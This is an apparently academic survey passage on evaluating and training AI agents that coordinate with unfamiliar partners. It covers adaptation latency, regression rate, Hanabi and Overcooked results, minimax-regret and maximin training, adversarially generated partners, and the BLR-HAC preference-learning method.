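Average latency can be misleading when an agent never reaches the standard with some partners. Over ten encounters, with failure counted as 11, an agent that takes three encounters with half its partners and fails with the rest averages (3 + 11) / 2, or 7. An agent that takes seven with every partner has the same average. Reporting the share of partners with whom each agent ever reached the standard would distinguish them.

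A short latency isn't always desirable. An agent that adopts its partner's convention at once never finds out whether the partner could have switched to a better one. The agent in *ConventionPlay* learns to test this before it settles on a convention, and it outperformed existing methods when its partners could follow multiple conventions.

Latency also stops counting once the agent has reached the standard. Agent C has the best possible latency and then gets steadily worse. Qian and colleagues propose a separate measure for such losses, the *regression rate*:

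ρ = (tasks passed before the change and failed after it) / (tasks passed before the change)

Suppose an agent passes 40 of a user's 50 tasks. After an update, it fails six of those but passes six that it used to fail. Its accuracy stays at 80%, but its regression rate is 15%, and the user now has to check work they had learned to trust.

Each user needs their own list of tasks, because the same change can affect users differently. In an example from Qian and colleagues, a light user's agent with no stored skills may recover from a tool update after one failed call. A heavy user's agent may have learned to write reports using the old format, and a bad repair can spread errors into unrelated work. Qian and colleagues examined 15 public benchmarks and found none that applied the same change to users with different histories and measured how the effects spread. Their own measures are still proposals,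 illustrated with small controlled examples.

An agent that updates its weights to suit a new partner may become worse with an earlier one. Adaptation regret measured with the new partner doesn't capture this decline, so an evaluator should bring the earlier partner back and test the agent again.

### Hanabi results since 2023

Later work suggests that Off-Belief Learning's poor start was largely due to the partners. In *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025) built simulated partners from more than 100,000 two-player games between people on a Hanabi website, then improved them with further training that kept them close to human play. An Off-Belief agent trained without human games averaged 21.04 points with these partners over 1,000 games, while an agent trained by ordinary self-play averaged 10.16. The simulated partners averaged 22.76 among themselves.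 A method's first score can therefore be low with agents that learned private conventions but high with partners who play like people.

Dizdarević and colleagues also examine learning from limited data, but the learning happens before the encounter instead of during it. Entrants may study 1,858 recorded two-player games. One method learns to imitate the players and then trains a best response to the imitation. It scored 19.41 with the 1,858 games and 22.59 with the full collection, which is about 54 times as large. These scores show how much an agent gains from knowing the population, but they don't measure how fast it learns about one partner, since the test partners keep the same policy and the agent is not expected to improve from one game to the next.

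Language models do better than chance in Hanabi but worse than the specialised agents in two-player games. With the same human-like partners, DeepSeek-R1 averaged 5.43 points, or 9.91 when the prompt described the players' conventions. Its median was 0 in both cases, so at least half the games ended with no points, because a team that makes three mistakes loses all its points. The mean does not show how often this happens, so an evaluator could report the share of games that score 0 for each part of the learning curve.

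*Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 language models, the best of which averaged around 15 to 18 points. DeepSeek-R1 scored 14.2 in the two-player games. That score is not comparable with the 5.43 or 9.91, because the model was playing with a copy of itself and a losing team kept the points it had when it failed, a scoring rule that can raise scores without any improvement in coordination.

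Pairs of different models scored between what the weaker and stronger models scored with their own copies. Agents trained by reinforcement learning often do far worse than that with unfamiliar partners. In one version of the test, each model wrote notes for its next turn, but these covered only the current game, so the study has no learning curve across games with the same partner.

### Learning within tens of encounters

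Agents have adapted much faster in other games. In *CooT*, Wang, Chuang and colleagues (2025) trained a network for Overcooked that reads its last five episodes with a partner and predicts the best response's next action. With its weights frozen and no history at the start, it played 50 episodes in a row with each unseen partner. Its average performance across five kitchens improved during the first 15 episodes and then levelled off.

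The network's average return was 68.8, versus 56.2 for an agent trained by Hidden-Utility Self-Play. Updating that agent's weights during the 50 episodes raised its average only to 56.3, which is consistent with the slow learning in Hanabi. The network's average was 57% of the best response's return, and the time spent learning can't explain most of the remaining gap. Even if the network had earned nothing in the first 15 episodes, averaging about 81% of the best response's return in the other 35 would have brought it to 57% overall. It earned points from the start, so its settled level must have been below 81%.

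Wang, Chuang and colleagues also replaced the partner without warning and counted the episodes until the network performed as well as it normally did with the new one. This took one to six episodes, with an average of 3.67. The test used only three kinds of partner in one kitchen, and it did not bring the first partner back. Since the network takes only five episodes as input, it would have no record of that partner by then and would have to learn again. A household robot shared by two people could face this problem every day.

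Jing and colleagues found almost no adaptation in similar agents. Learning curves were flat over 100 episodes with each partner, and longer histories, larger networks and information about the partner's actions made little difference. Wang, Chuang and colleagues based their network on one of the methods Jing and colleagues tested. The results may differ because Wang, Chuang and colleagues drew training and test partners from the same pool, while Jing and colleagues used hand-written test partners unlike those in training. Fast adaptation to new partners from the training pool is weak evidence that an agent will adapt quickly to partners from outside it.

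Some of the flat curves were also high, but almost entirely because of the partner's work. With the most self-reliant partners, the trained agents earned 40 points in four of the six familiar kitchens, while an agent that moved at random earned between 35 and 40.

Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, found a direct conflict between first encounters and repeated ones among language models. In their one-round game, Alice sees a cat or a dog and Bob has to guess which. She can switch a light on or leave it off, but they have not agreed on what the light means. A right guess earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 10. Alice can also give up 5 points to show Bob the animal, which guarantees a total of 5. A second version repeats essentially the same problem for ten rounds, so the players can discover a code and keep using it.

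The researchers paired each model with a copy of itself, with and without an instruction to avoid arbitrary conventions.

| | One round | Ten rounds | Adaptation regret over ten rounds (C* = 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | −0.75 | 95.8 | 4.2 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast with the instruction | 5.00 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.50 | 82.7 | 17.3 |
| GPT-5.2 with the instruction | 5.00 | 50.0 | 50.0 |

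The instruction made both models take the safe option every time, which is the best choice for strangers who meet once. Over ten rounds, two strangers could try a code in the first round and reverse it if it failed. They would average 0 in that round and 10 in each of the other nine, for a total of 90. Hayler and colleagues note that Off-Belief Learning would have the same difficulty as the instructed models, because it ignores any convention that forms during play.

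The instruction did prevent the worst outcomes. Without it, GPT-5.2 finished the ten rounds below the safe total of 50 in 16% of runs, and Grok did so in 4%. With it, neither model finished below 50 in any run.

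## Averaging over people or guarding against the worst result

Suppose an assistant must choose a breakfast for someone before it learns anything about them. Option A contains nuts and option B doesn't. Ninety percent of users want A and lose 1 point if they get B, because they are slightly disappointed. The other 10% want B because nuts make them ill, and they lose 10 points if they get A.

| Policy | Accuracy | A-user's regret | B-user's regret | Average regret | Largest regret |
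|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 90% | 0 | 10 | 1.0 | 10 |
| Always B | 10% | 1 | 0 | 0.9 | 1 |
| B ten times in eleven, at random | 17% | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

Always choosing A is 90% accurate but wrong for every B-user. Always choosing B is wrong for nine people in ten, but its average regret is lower because a B-user loses more than nine times as much from a wrong choice as an A-user does. The random policy makes the largest regret as small as possible, because choosing B more or less often would raise one group's regret above 0.91.

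Unlike the largest regret, average regret depends on how common each preference is. If only 5% of users wanted B, always choosing A would have an average regret of 0.5 and always choosing B would have an average regret of 0.95, but their largest regrets would still be 10 and 1, respectively.

Maximizing the lowest return also ignores how common each type of user is, but it requires information that the table lacks. If the right breakfast is worth 10 to everyone, and the wrong one is worth 9 to an A-user and 0 to a B-user, the best policy under this rule is the random one in the table. If the right breakfast is instead worth 1 to an A-user and 10 to a B-user, and the wrong one is worth 0 to both, the regrets are the same, but the best policy chooses B only once in eleven times. This rule gives A-users priority because even the right breakfast is worth little to them.

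### Comparing one person's loss with another's

All of these results depend on the claim that a B-user loses ten times as much as an A-user. An assistant can't learn this from corrections alone. Multiplying all of a person's rewards by ten leaves their order of preference unchanged, so a person who always chooses the best option would behave the same way. The problem remains when people make mistakes. In the formula De Peuter and Kaski use for accepting advice, doubling every value Q and halving the reliability β leaves the predicted behaviour unchanged, so a user who rejects A every time may care a great deal or may just be consistent.

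The evidence has to come from another source, such as the time needed to undo an error, the money lost, or the risk of injury. Choosing any of these measures is a judgement about what matters. Losing ten minutes may matter little to one person but make another miss a train, and the amount people would pay to avoid an error depends partly on how much money they have.

Average regret and largest regret require comparing people's losses, so adding 5 points to every return one person might receive changes neither. The lowest return requires comparing how well off people are overall, so the same addition can change it. Multiplying one person's returns by ten can change all three measures.

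A common way to avoid the comparison is to rescale each person's returns so that their worst outcome is 0 and their best is 1. In the breakfast example, a wrong choice then gives everyone a regret of 1. Always choosing A has an average regret of 0.1 and always choosing B has 0.9, so the ranking is the same as for accuracy. This rescaling assumes that the difference between the best and worst outcomes matters equally to everyone, whether it is a mild disappointment or an illness.

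The result also depends on which outcomes the evaluator includes. Suppose the evaluator adds dropping the bowl, which takes 20 points from any user. On the new scale, a wrong breakfast gives an A-user a regret of 0.05 and a B-user a regret of 0.5. Average regret is 0.05 for always choosing A and 0.045 for always choosing B, so the ranking reverses, even though neither policy ever drops a bowl.

Rescaling is better justified in cooperative games, where both players receive the same points and dividing by the best response's return, as *JaxAHT* does, corrects for the partner's skill. When people have different preferences, the same division adds the assumption that everyone has the same amount at stake. Hinckeldey and colleagues make a similar assumption when they average over simulated patients, because they give every patient the same maximum preference reward. Treating stakes as equal can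 be a reasonable policy, like giving each person one vote, but the evaluator should state it as a choice.

### Three rules for an unknown population

A developer who doesn't know how common each preference is can't calculate the true average. Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, connect three ways of training agents to three older rules for making decisions under ignorance:

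- Laplace's principle of insufficient reason treats all cases as equally likely. In training, this means drawing cases uniformly at random.
- Wald's maximin principle makes the lowest return as high as possible. In training, an adversary looks for cases where the agent earns little.
- Savage's minimax regret makes the largest regret as small as possible. In training, an adversary looks for cases where another policy would do much better than the agent.

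*ConventionPlay* describes uniform sampling as the established way to train agents for unfamiliar partners. Minimax regret has also been used to learn what people want. Dennis and colleagues cite work by Regan and Boutilier, who used it to guide which preferences to ask a user about.

Dennis and colleagues studied mazes rather than partners. An adversary rewarded for lowering the agent's return soon builds mazes with no path to the goal, from which the agent learns nothing. Their method, PAIRED, trains a second agent alongside the first and rewards the adversary for the difference between their returns. In a maze with no solution, both agents get zero return, so the adversary gets no reward. It gets more reward from mazes that the second agent can solve and the first can't yet, and these get harder as the first agent learns.

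They also prove that, under certain conditions, a minimax-regret policy succeeds wherever success is possible. Suppose every success has a return between 8 and 10, every failure has a return between 0 and 2, and some policy succeeds in every solvable case. That policy's regret is never more than 2. Any policy that fails in a solvable case has a regret of at least 6 there, so it can't be a minimax-regret policy. Maximin doesn't guarantee this. If the return in one case is always 0, every policy has a lowest return of 0, so maximin ranks them all equally, whatever they do in the other cases.

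There may be no policy that succeeds with every partner. Wang and colleagues describe two agents who each pick up one of two objects at the same time and succeed only if they pick different ones. One type of partner always takes the first object and another always takes the second. No policy always succeeds with both types, and an agent minimizes its largest regret by choosing at random.

### An adversary that chooses among known partners

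Villin, Kleine Buening and Dimitrakakis (2025), in *A Minimax Approach to Ad Hoc Teamwork*, apply both worst-case rules to partners. They begin with a fixed set of training partners and set up a game. The agent chooses a policy π, and an adversary chooses β, the share of encounters that each partner θ gets:

Maximin utility: max over π of min over β of Σ β(θ) · V(π, θ)

Minimax regret: min over π of max over β of Σ β(θ) · Regret(π, θ)

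With a finite number of partners, states and actions, neither side gains from seeing the other's choice first. The agent that solves the maximin game is therefore guaranteed an average return of at least the value of the game for every mixture of training partners. An agent trained on a uniform mixture has the best average return for that mixture, but no guarantee for any other.

The maximin game breaks down if it includes a partner with whom every policy earns 0. The adversary can choose that partner every time, and then nothing the agent does will change its score. In the regret game, the adversary gains nothing by choosing this partner, because the best response also earns 0 and the agent's regret is therefore 0.

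When Villin and colleagues use maximin, they assume that the agent's behaviour makes some difference with every partner, but a milder form of the problem remains. Suppose the agent can earn a return of at most 2 with one partner and 100 with another, and it earns 2 and 10. Its lowest return can't go any higher, so maximin doesn't reward it for improving on the 10. Minimax regret does, because the agent's regret is 0 with the first partner and 90 with the second.

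The training algorithm alternates between the two sides:

1. Start with a random policy and give every partner equal weight.
2. Estimate the agent's return with each partner. For minimax regret, subtract it from the best response's return.
3. Shift weight toward partners with low returns or, in the regret version, toward those with high regret. Then adjust the weights so that none is negative and they add up to 1.
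4. Improve the policy a little for the current mixture of partners, and repeat from step 2.

Suppose the agent earns 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 with three equally weighted partners, and the best responses to those partners earn 1.0, 0.6 and 0.35. With the step size of 0.4 from the paper's cooking experiment, the maximin adversary changes the weights to 21%, 33% and 45%, and the regret adversary changes them to 35%, 31% and 33%. The agent earns the least with the third partner but has the most to gain with the first. The policy update in step 4 is the same in both versions except for the mixture of partners, because the best response's return doesn't depend on the agent's policy.

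### A guarantee for similar partners

Real partners will differ from those in training. Villin and colleagues measure the distance between two partners by adding up the differences in their action probabilities, in the situation where these differ most. If one partner always cooperates and another does so 75% of the time, the distance is 0.25 + 0.25, or 0.5. Suppose every real partner is within a distance ε of some training partner, each episode has T steps, and no single reward is larger than r. Then

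lowest return with real partners > best lowest return in training − εT²r / 2

largest regret with real partners < smallest largest regret in training + εT²r

No similar guarantee exists for the average, because all the real partners might resemble the worst one in training.

These bounds loosen quickly as episodes get longer. With 1,000 steps, the allowance for the lowest return is smaller than the largest possible total reward only if ε is below 0.002. The bounds are loose even in the paper's three-round experiment. With ε = 0.5 and r = 5, the allowance is 11.25 for return and 22.5 for regret, but an agent can earn at most 15 points. Evidence that the method works with new partners therefore has to come from the tests.

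### Results in the Prisoner's Dilemma

In the paper's version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players who cooperate earn 4 each and two who defect earn 1 each. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the other earns 0. The agent plays three rounds with each of nine simple strategies, such as always defecting or copying the other player's last move, and also plays with a copy of itself. The test uses 512 new partners within a distance of 0.5 of the training partners.

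| Agent | Training: average | Training: lowest | Training: largest regret | Test: average | Test: lowest | Test: largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximin utility | 7.69 | 3.00 | 9.00 | 8.34 | 3.00 | 9.00 |
| Minimax regret | 8.23 | 2.26 | 3.79 | 7.96 | 2.78 | 4.35 |
| Uniform mixture of partners | 8.54 | 2.00 | 4.97 | 8.07 | 2.48 | 5.63 |
| Earlier versions of itself | 7.06 | 0.14 | 10.56 | 6.33 | 0.56 | 9.96 |
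| Self-play | 7.25 | 0.47 | 10.19 | 6.49 | 0.86 | 9.65 |
| Random moves | 7.40 | 1.50 | 5.50 | 7.47 | 2.18 | 5.20 |

In training, each of the first three agents scored best on the measure it was trained for. The maximin agent mostly defects, which earns 1 point per round, or 3 in total, with a partner who always defects. The agent trained on a uniform mixture learned something close to "cooperate until the other player defects", which earns 2 in total with the same partner. The maximin agent's caution therefore gains it one point in the worst case, but loses it more in other cases. When it meets a copy of itself, for example, both defect and earn 3 each when they could have earned 12, which gives the regret of 9. Its largest regret is higher than that of an agent that moves at random.

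Villin and colleagues attribute part of this to training, in which the adversary kept choosing defectors, so the agent never learned what to do with a partner who cooperates. They suggest that another policy could keep the same lowest return with a better average and a lower largest regret. Such a policy could have a better average, but its largest regret would be no lower, because an agent must defect in every round to earn 3 with a constant defector, and two copies of that agent would then defect against each other in every round.

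The score also leaves out the partner's payoff. An agent that defects against a cooperator earns 5 and leaves the partner with 0, which is the opposite of assistance. Defecting earns one point more than cooperating in any single round, so the maximin agent's high average in the test may come partly from exploiting its partners. The cooking test is more relevant to assistance because both cooks earn 20 points for each soup.

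### Results in the kitchen

For the cooking test, Villin and colleagues trained ten partners that differed in how heavily they weighted penalties and the other cook's reward. They then trained each agent with these partners in two kitchens and tested it with ten new partners trained the same way. A second test used scenarios from Melting Pot, a public benchmark with its own partners. Each cell gives the average return, the lowest return and the largest regret, in that order.

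| Agent | Training partners | New partners | Melting Pot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximin utility | 266.9 / 225.3 / 266.0 | 195.7 / 66.0 / 266.4 | 273.8 / 224.9 / 118.0 |
| Minimax regret | 232.0 / 144.3 / 230.7 | 172.2 / 65.1 / 248.2 | 206.8 / 148.7 / 187.1 |
| Uniform mixture of partners | 209.7 / 96.8 / 357.6 | 151.4 / 33.6 / 327.1 | 171.8 / 106.3 / 228.1 |
| Earlier versions of itself | 129.9 / 0.2 / 483.5 | 152.2 / 16.7 / 369.7 | 121.5 / 40.7 / 294.8 |
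| Self-play | 124.8 / 15.7 / 460.8 | 117.4 / 6.7 / 367.5 | 101.2 / 29.0 / 293.4 |

In the Melting Pot scenarios, the maximin agent's largest regret was 118, much lower than the 187 of the minimax-regret agent, which was trained to minimise this measure. With the new partners, the minimax-regret agent's largest regret was 18 points lower than the maximin agent's, but the standard error of that difference is 28.

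This result is weak evidence for maximin as an aim. The agent trained on a uniform mixture should have had the highest average with its training partners, because it was trained to maximise that average. Its average was 57 points lower than the maximin agent's, so it can't have come close to the best policy for its own aim. In one kitchen, it earned almost nothing with at least one training partner throughout training. Villin and colleagues suggest that the changing mixture acts as a curriculum and speeds up learning. They also suspect that their estimates of the best responses were too rough for the regret version to work well. Each agent had three training runs and the same budget, so the table mostly shows which method learned fastest.

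*Beyond Bayesian Nash* (2026) compares similar objectives in games between opposing teams. It finds no clear difference in worst-case regret between agents trained to minimize regret and agents trained for maximin, against any of three opponents. A user normally lacks an opponent's reasons to do harm, so the finding may not carry over to assistants.

### When the largest regret can't be reduced

Minimax regret also has a weakness when some regret is unavoidable. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) illustrates it with an agent that chooses among 64 levers, one of which is correct. In some rounds the agent can see which lever is correct, and it earns 1 for choosing correctly and −1 for choosing wrongly. In other rounds the answer is hidden, and the rewards are 10 and −10.

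When the answer is hidden, the agent can only guess. Its average score is −9.7 and the best possible is 10, so its regret is 19.7. When the answer is visible, its regret can't exceed 2, even if it always chooses wrong. An adversary looking for high regret therefore almost always hides the answer, and the agent never learns to use the answer when it is visible. Under minimax regret, this agent is as good as one that picks the correct lever whenever the answer is visible, since both have a maximum regret of 19.7.

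The proposed remedy first finds a minimax-regret policy and fixes its behaviour in every situation that can arise in the worst cases. It then minimises the largest regret over the remaining cases, and repeats this until none are left. In the lever game, an agent trained this way guessed as well as before when the answer was hidden and was always right when it was visible.

Beukman and colleagues designed their experiments to show the problem, and they say it has not been serious in many earlier benchmarks. It seems more likely with assistants, because people with opposite preferences often look identical at first. An adversary could then devote most of the training to a high-regret first decision that practice cannot improve.

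### ROTATE: an adversary that creates partners

Villin and colleagues' adversary can only choose among existing partners, whereas the adversary in ROTATE, Wang and colleagues' method, trains new ones. ROTATE uses *cooperative regret*, the paper's name for regret against the best response. Minimising average regret is equivalent to maximising average return, and the true population of partners is unknown. Wang and colleagues therefore aim to minimise the worst-case regret over all competent partners, meaning those with whom some agent can earn at least a set return K. The figures below come from the revised version of the paper.

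Training alternates between two phases. In the first, the agent's policy stays fixed while a generator trains a new partner, along with a best response to that partner, to maximize the agent's cooperative regret. In the second, the agent trains with partners drawn at random from all those created so far. Keeping the old partners stops the agent from forgetting how to work with them, and the agent did worse on five of the six tasks tested when they weren't kept. Drawing partners at random also limits the stagnation that Beukman and colleagues describe, because partners with whom regret is unavoidable can't dominate training.

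### Partners who sabotage

Minimax regret gives an adversary no reason to choose a partner who is useless to everyone. But an adversary that can design partners can create one who works well with a single best response and ruins the task for anyone else. Wang and colleagues call an objective that rewards this an incentive to *sabotage*. This partner produces high regret but teaches the agent little, because nothing the agent does after its first unexpected move affects the result.

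Their first countermeasure adds a bonus for competence. The generator maximises

cooperative regret + λ · (best response's return with the partner)

where λ sets the size of the bonus. If R_max is the highest return any partner achieves with its best response, and R_min is the lowest return any partner achieves with the current agent, then a partner who maximises this objective satisfies

best response's return ≥ (λ · R_max + R_min) / (λ + 1)

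The bound holds because the generator could always create the most competent partner, which would score at least λ · R_max since regret is never negative, so the partner it chooses must score at least as much. The chosen partner's score is (λ + 1) times its best response's return minus the agent's return, and the agent's return is at least R_min. Rearranging gives the bound. If R_max is 100 and R_min is 0, a λ of 1 guarantees a best-response return of at least 50, and a λ of 3 guarantees at least 75.

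This bound covers only complete episodes that begin in the normal way. A partner could still be competent along the path its best response takes and useless everywhere else. ROTATE therefore uses *per-state regret*, measured from situations in the middle of an episode. The partner and the agent play for a while, and then the best response takes over from the agent. If the partner has already made success impossible, the best response does badly too, and the generator loses its competence bonus. ROTATE also lets the agent take over from the best response. A second theorem gives a similar bound, averaged over the situations that occur in both kinds of play.

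Wang and colleagues tested this in a five-round game where two players earn a point by choosing the same side of a coin. Either player can also sabotage, which costs a point and ends the game. Partners trained to maximise regret over whole episodes were almost certain to sabotage in more than a third of the possible situations, while partners trained by ROTATE almost never sabotaged. Adding a competence bonus to whole-episode regret helped less than ROTATE did, and even with λ = 5 the average probability of sabotage was 0.21.

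The theorems assume that the generator finds the best partner for its objective, which real training doesn't guarantee. In a foraging task, two of 30 generated partners stood still. In an Overcooked kitchen, the researchers found seven recognisable conventions, such as passing onions over the counter or always walking clockwise, and saw no blocking or hoarding.

### Results with unfamiliar partners

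The main test used five Overcooked kitchens and Level-Based Foraging, in which two agents collect food on a grid. Each task had 9 to 13 test partners. The table compares ROTATE with two of its six competitors. CoMeDi is an earlier method that creates partners with different conventions. Minimax Return follows ROTATE's procedure, but its generator is trained to lower the agent's return, which makes it a form of maximin training. The last three columns show the result with the partner each method served worst, as a share of the best response's estimated return.

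| Task | ROTATE, mean | CoMeDi, mean | Minimax Return, mean | ROTATE, worst | CoMeDi, worst | Minimax Return, worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging (% of food) | 89.5 | 85.8 | 19.0 | 79% | 78% | 15% |
| Cramped Room | 175.1 | 145.2 | 107.9 | 34% | 27% | 28% |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 251.7 | 168.3 | 258.6 | 56% | 37% | 64% |
| Counter Circuit | 83.2 | 71.7 | 64.6 | 39% | 24% | 31% |
| Coordination Ring | 115.5 | 111.6 | 77.9 | 42% | 28% | 26% |
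| Forced Coordination | 107.0 | 103.5 | 36.3 | 47% | 42% | 16% |

ROTATE had both the highest mean and the best result with the worst-served partner on five of the six tasks, even counting the four competitors not shown. Its lead over CoMeDi is small in the last two kitchens. Results with the worst-served partner are also modest in absolute terms. In Cramped Room, one partner got only about a third of what a best response could have achieved.

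Minimax Return performed best in Asymmetric Advantages, where each cook can work alone, but did very badly in foraging and Forced Coordination, where neither agent can succeed without the other. These failures are the reverse of Villin and colleagues' result, in which maximin did best, probably because their adversary could only choose among partners already trained to cook, while the adversary here could create partners who make success impossible. Maximin looks usable when the developer supplies the partners and has checked that each can be helped.

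ROTATE's advantage was less clear when it was paired with models that imitate human players. It had the highest mean in two of the five kitchens and was within 3 percentage points of the best method in the others. But it was more consistent than the other methods, never scoring below 61% of what the imitation models score with copies of themselves. CoMeDi fell to 43% in one kitchen and Minimax Return to 25% in another.

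*JaxAHT*, whose corresponding author also led the work on ROTATE, repeated the comparison, giving each method the same computing budget and tuning each one separately. ROTATE, CoMeDi and the much simpler Fictitious Co-Play were the strongest overall, and each was best on at least one task. Part of the reported advantage of newer methods over Fictitious Co-Play may therefore have come from unequal tuning.

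### The cost and error of best responses

Training with regret takes a lot of computation because every partner needs a best response. In Villin and colleagues' cooking test, estimating one took 10 million steps, a quarter of the number used to train an agent, so ten partners required two and a half times as many steps as training the agent. Villin and colleagues suggest using rougher estimates, sampling only some of the partners, or training for maximin if every partner can be helped. ROTATE trains each best response along with its partner, but starts both from scratch every time, which Wang and colleagues list as a limitation.

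Errors in these estimates matter more for the largest regret than for the average. Wang and colleagues retrained the best responses to five partners in Counter Circuit with twice as much training. The new returns averaged only 0.9 points higher, but the change for individual partners ranged from −29 to +23. The agent's regret in Counter Circuit peaked at between 25 and 50 points during training, so an error with one partner can be about as large as the regret. *JaxAHT* suggests estimating best responses by starting from agents that already cooperate well with many partners, since such agents sometimes beat a best response trained for one partner.

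Evaluators face a similar problem, because the largest of several noisy measurements is usually too high. If an agent's true regret is 10 with each of 12 partners, and each measurement has a standard error of 5, the largest measured regret will be about 18 on average. The evaluator can avoid this by using one set of episodes to find the worst-served partner and a new set to measure that partner's regret.

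### Too much caution

Worst-case training can also make an agent too cautious for the people it will usually meet, as happened in the Prisoner's Dilemma. One way to reduce this caution is to limit the adversary to plausible populations. Villin and colleagues mention this option but allow every mixture for simplicity. In the breakfast example, a developer might be sure that no more than 5% of users want B. Always choosing A then has an average regret of at most 0.5, whatever the exact share, and no other policy has a better guarantee. This protects the developer from misjudging the population, but each B-user still has a regret of 10.

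A developer who wants to protect each person can instead set a limit on regret and find the best average within it. If no user's regret may exceed 2, the assistant has to choose B at least 80% of the time. With 5% B-users, the lowest average regret within this limit is 0.86, compared with 0.5 for always choosing A. The limit raises the average by 0.36 because the majority, who prefer A, now usually get B. Stating this increase makes the decision easier to discuss.

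### Partners who resemble no one

Partners invented by an adversary may be unlike any real user. Besides adding a competence bonus, as ROTATE does, researchers have tried restricting what the adversary can create. *Improving Human-AI Coordination through Online Adversarial Training and Generative Models* (2025) first trains a generative model on cooperative partners only and then freezes it. The adversary searches this model for partners with whom the agent has high regret, so it should find only partners who cooperate. But the search is unlikely to find kinds of people missing from the model's training data. *Unsupervised Partner Design Enables Robust Ad-hoc Teamwork* creates partners during training, without a ready-made population, and selects them by how much the agent can learn from them.

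More cooperative partners aren't always better for training. In Counter Circuit, ROTATE's agent did best with unfamiliar partners when the competence bonus was moderate. A larger bonus raised its returns in training but lowered them with unfamiliar partners. In foraging, a larger bonus improved both.

A competence requirement can also exclude real people. Wang and colleagues describe a robot cook that works well but stops for the rest of the episode if anyone comes too close. It may do this for safety, but no partner can succeed once it has stopped. A patient who refuses further help after a rough touch would behave the same way, as would a user who gives up on a robot after one misplaced dish. ROTATE's objective discourages the generator from creating such partners, so a developer who expects them has to add them to the training set by hand.

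## Building an agent with a good start and fast learning

An assistant can reduce a person's regret by making better first guesses or by learning more from each correction. A large neural network can learn good first guesses from data on many people, but updating it during a task takes a lot of computation, so the person may have to wait for the robot. A small linear model updates almost instantly but can't capture a varied population, so its first guesses are poor. Newman and colleagues combined the two in BLR-HAC (Bootstrapped Logistic Regression for Human Agent Collaboration), where a large network sets up a small model that then learns from corrections.

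### How BLR-HAC learns from a correction

The small model is a table θ̂ of objects and places, the robot's estimate of the person's preference table θ. The method has four steps:

1. Train a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, on recorded episodes with many simulated people. The transformer reads a history of cupboard states, picks and corrections and outputs a table θ̂. Training adjusts it until its tables predict where each person wanted each object.
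2. Use the transformer's output as the starting table for a new person.
3. When the person picks up an object, put it in the place with the highest score in that object's row.
4. After the person's response, update the table and leave the transformer alone.

The update is

θ̂ ← θ̂ − α · [φ(o, aᴿ) − φ(o, aᶜ)]

where o is the object, aᴿ is the place the robot chose, aᶜ is the place the person wanted, and α is the learning rate, which sets the size of each step. φ(o, a) is a table with a 1 in the cell for object o and place a, and 0 everywhere else. The rule therefore takes α off the score of the wrong place and adds α to the score of the right one.

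For example, a mug might have scores of 4 for the top shelf, 1 for the middle and 3 for the bottom. The robot puts it on the top shelf and the person moves it to the bottom. With α = 1, the scores become 3, 1 and 4, so the robot puts the mug on the bottom shelf next time. If the robot had chosen the bottom shelf at the start, aᴿ and aᶜ would be the same and the two terms would cancel, leaving the scores unchanged.

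The rule as written is closer to the perceptron, an older method that learns only from errors, than to online logistic regression, which is what Newman and colleagues call it. Ordinary logistic regression also learns a little from correct placements. Under this rule, a place that leads by 0.1 points has the same lead after a hundred correct placements, so a single mistaken correction can change the robot's behaviour.

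A correction also leaves every other object's row unchanged. In the paper's illustration, the robot learns from one blue object where the next one belongs. This update can't do that because the table has no entry for colour. The transformer could learn such a pattern, but it only supplies the starting table.

### Accuracy before any updates

The simulation had 1,000 training preferences and 100 test preferences, and used cupboards with 5, 10 or 25 objects and an equal number of places. The paper gives both 100 and 1,000 as the number of training episodes per preference. To find out what makes a good start, Newman and colleagues compared four types of network. Each either predicted the place directly or produced a table of weights that the robot used to choose it. The figures are the percentage of correct placements with all weights frozen.

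| Network | 5 objects, direct | 5 objects, table | 10 objects, direct | 10 objects, table | 25 objects, direct | 25 objects, table |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shallow linear | 41.3 | 66.5 | 21.5 | 51.8 | 9.6 | 28.9 |
| Deep linear | 42.5 | 68.0 | 19.9 | 50.4 | 10.1 | 30.3 |
| Multi-layer perceptron | 60.5 | 75.9 | 36.1 | 65.3 | 12.0 | 35.8 |
| Transformer | 72.9 | 77.1 | 60.3 | 67.3 | 16.0 | 41.2 |

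Every network did better in every cupboard when it produced a table. In the largest cupboard, the direct transformer barely beat the 15.3% expected from guessing among vacant places, while the transformer that produced a table reached 41.2%. Part of this gain probably comes from the simulation, because the simulated people also choose places from a table of objects and places. A real person might want a bowl beside whichever plate is already there, which a fixed table of this kind can't represent.

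In this "zero-shot" test, the transformer still receives up to 50 earlier entries from the same person. If each entry is a complete step, 50 entries cover ten episodes in the smallest cupboard or two in the largest. Newman and colleagues do not say whether the history carries over between episodes, but even within one 25-object episode, the robot has received 24 answers from this person by the time it places the last object.

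To estimate roughly how much this could matter, suppose the four clusters of training preferences are equally common, each favours a random place for each object, and people within a cluster agree completely. A robot that knew all four clusters but had never met the person would get about 49% of first placements right with 5 places to choose from, and 31% with 25. These figures can't be compared directly with the published ones, which average over all placements, including later ones that are easier.

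### Adaptation and its cost

In the adaptation tests, BLR-HAC worked with each test preference for 20 episodes. Newman and colleagues compared it with a linear model that started from nothing and a transformer that took five training steps between episodes. BLR-HAC and the transformer both started well ahead of the linear model and then performed similarly. The linear model was further behind with larger cupboards, and when episodes were longer, it did not catch up within the 20.

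Updating BLR-HAC takes about twice as many operations as the table has cells, or 1,250 in the largest cupboard. Updating the transformer takes about 400 million, or 320,000 times as many. But a processor that performs 10 billion operations a second would update the transformer in only 0.04 seconds, so the saving would matter more on very weak hardware or with much larger networks than in this simulation.

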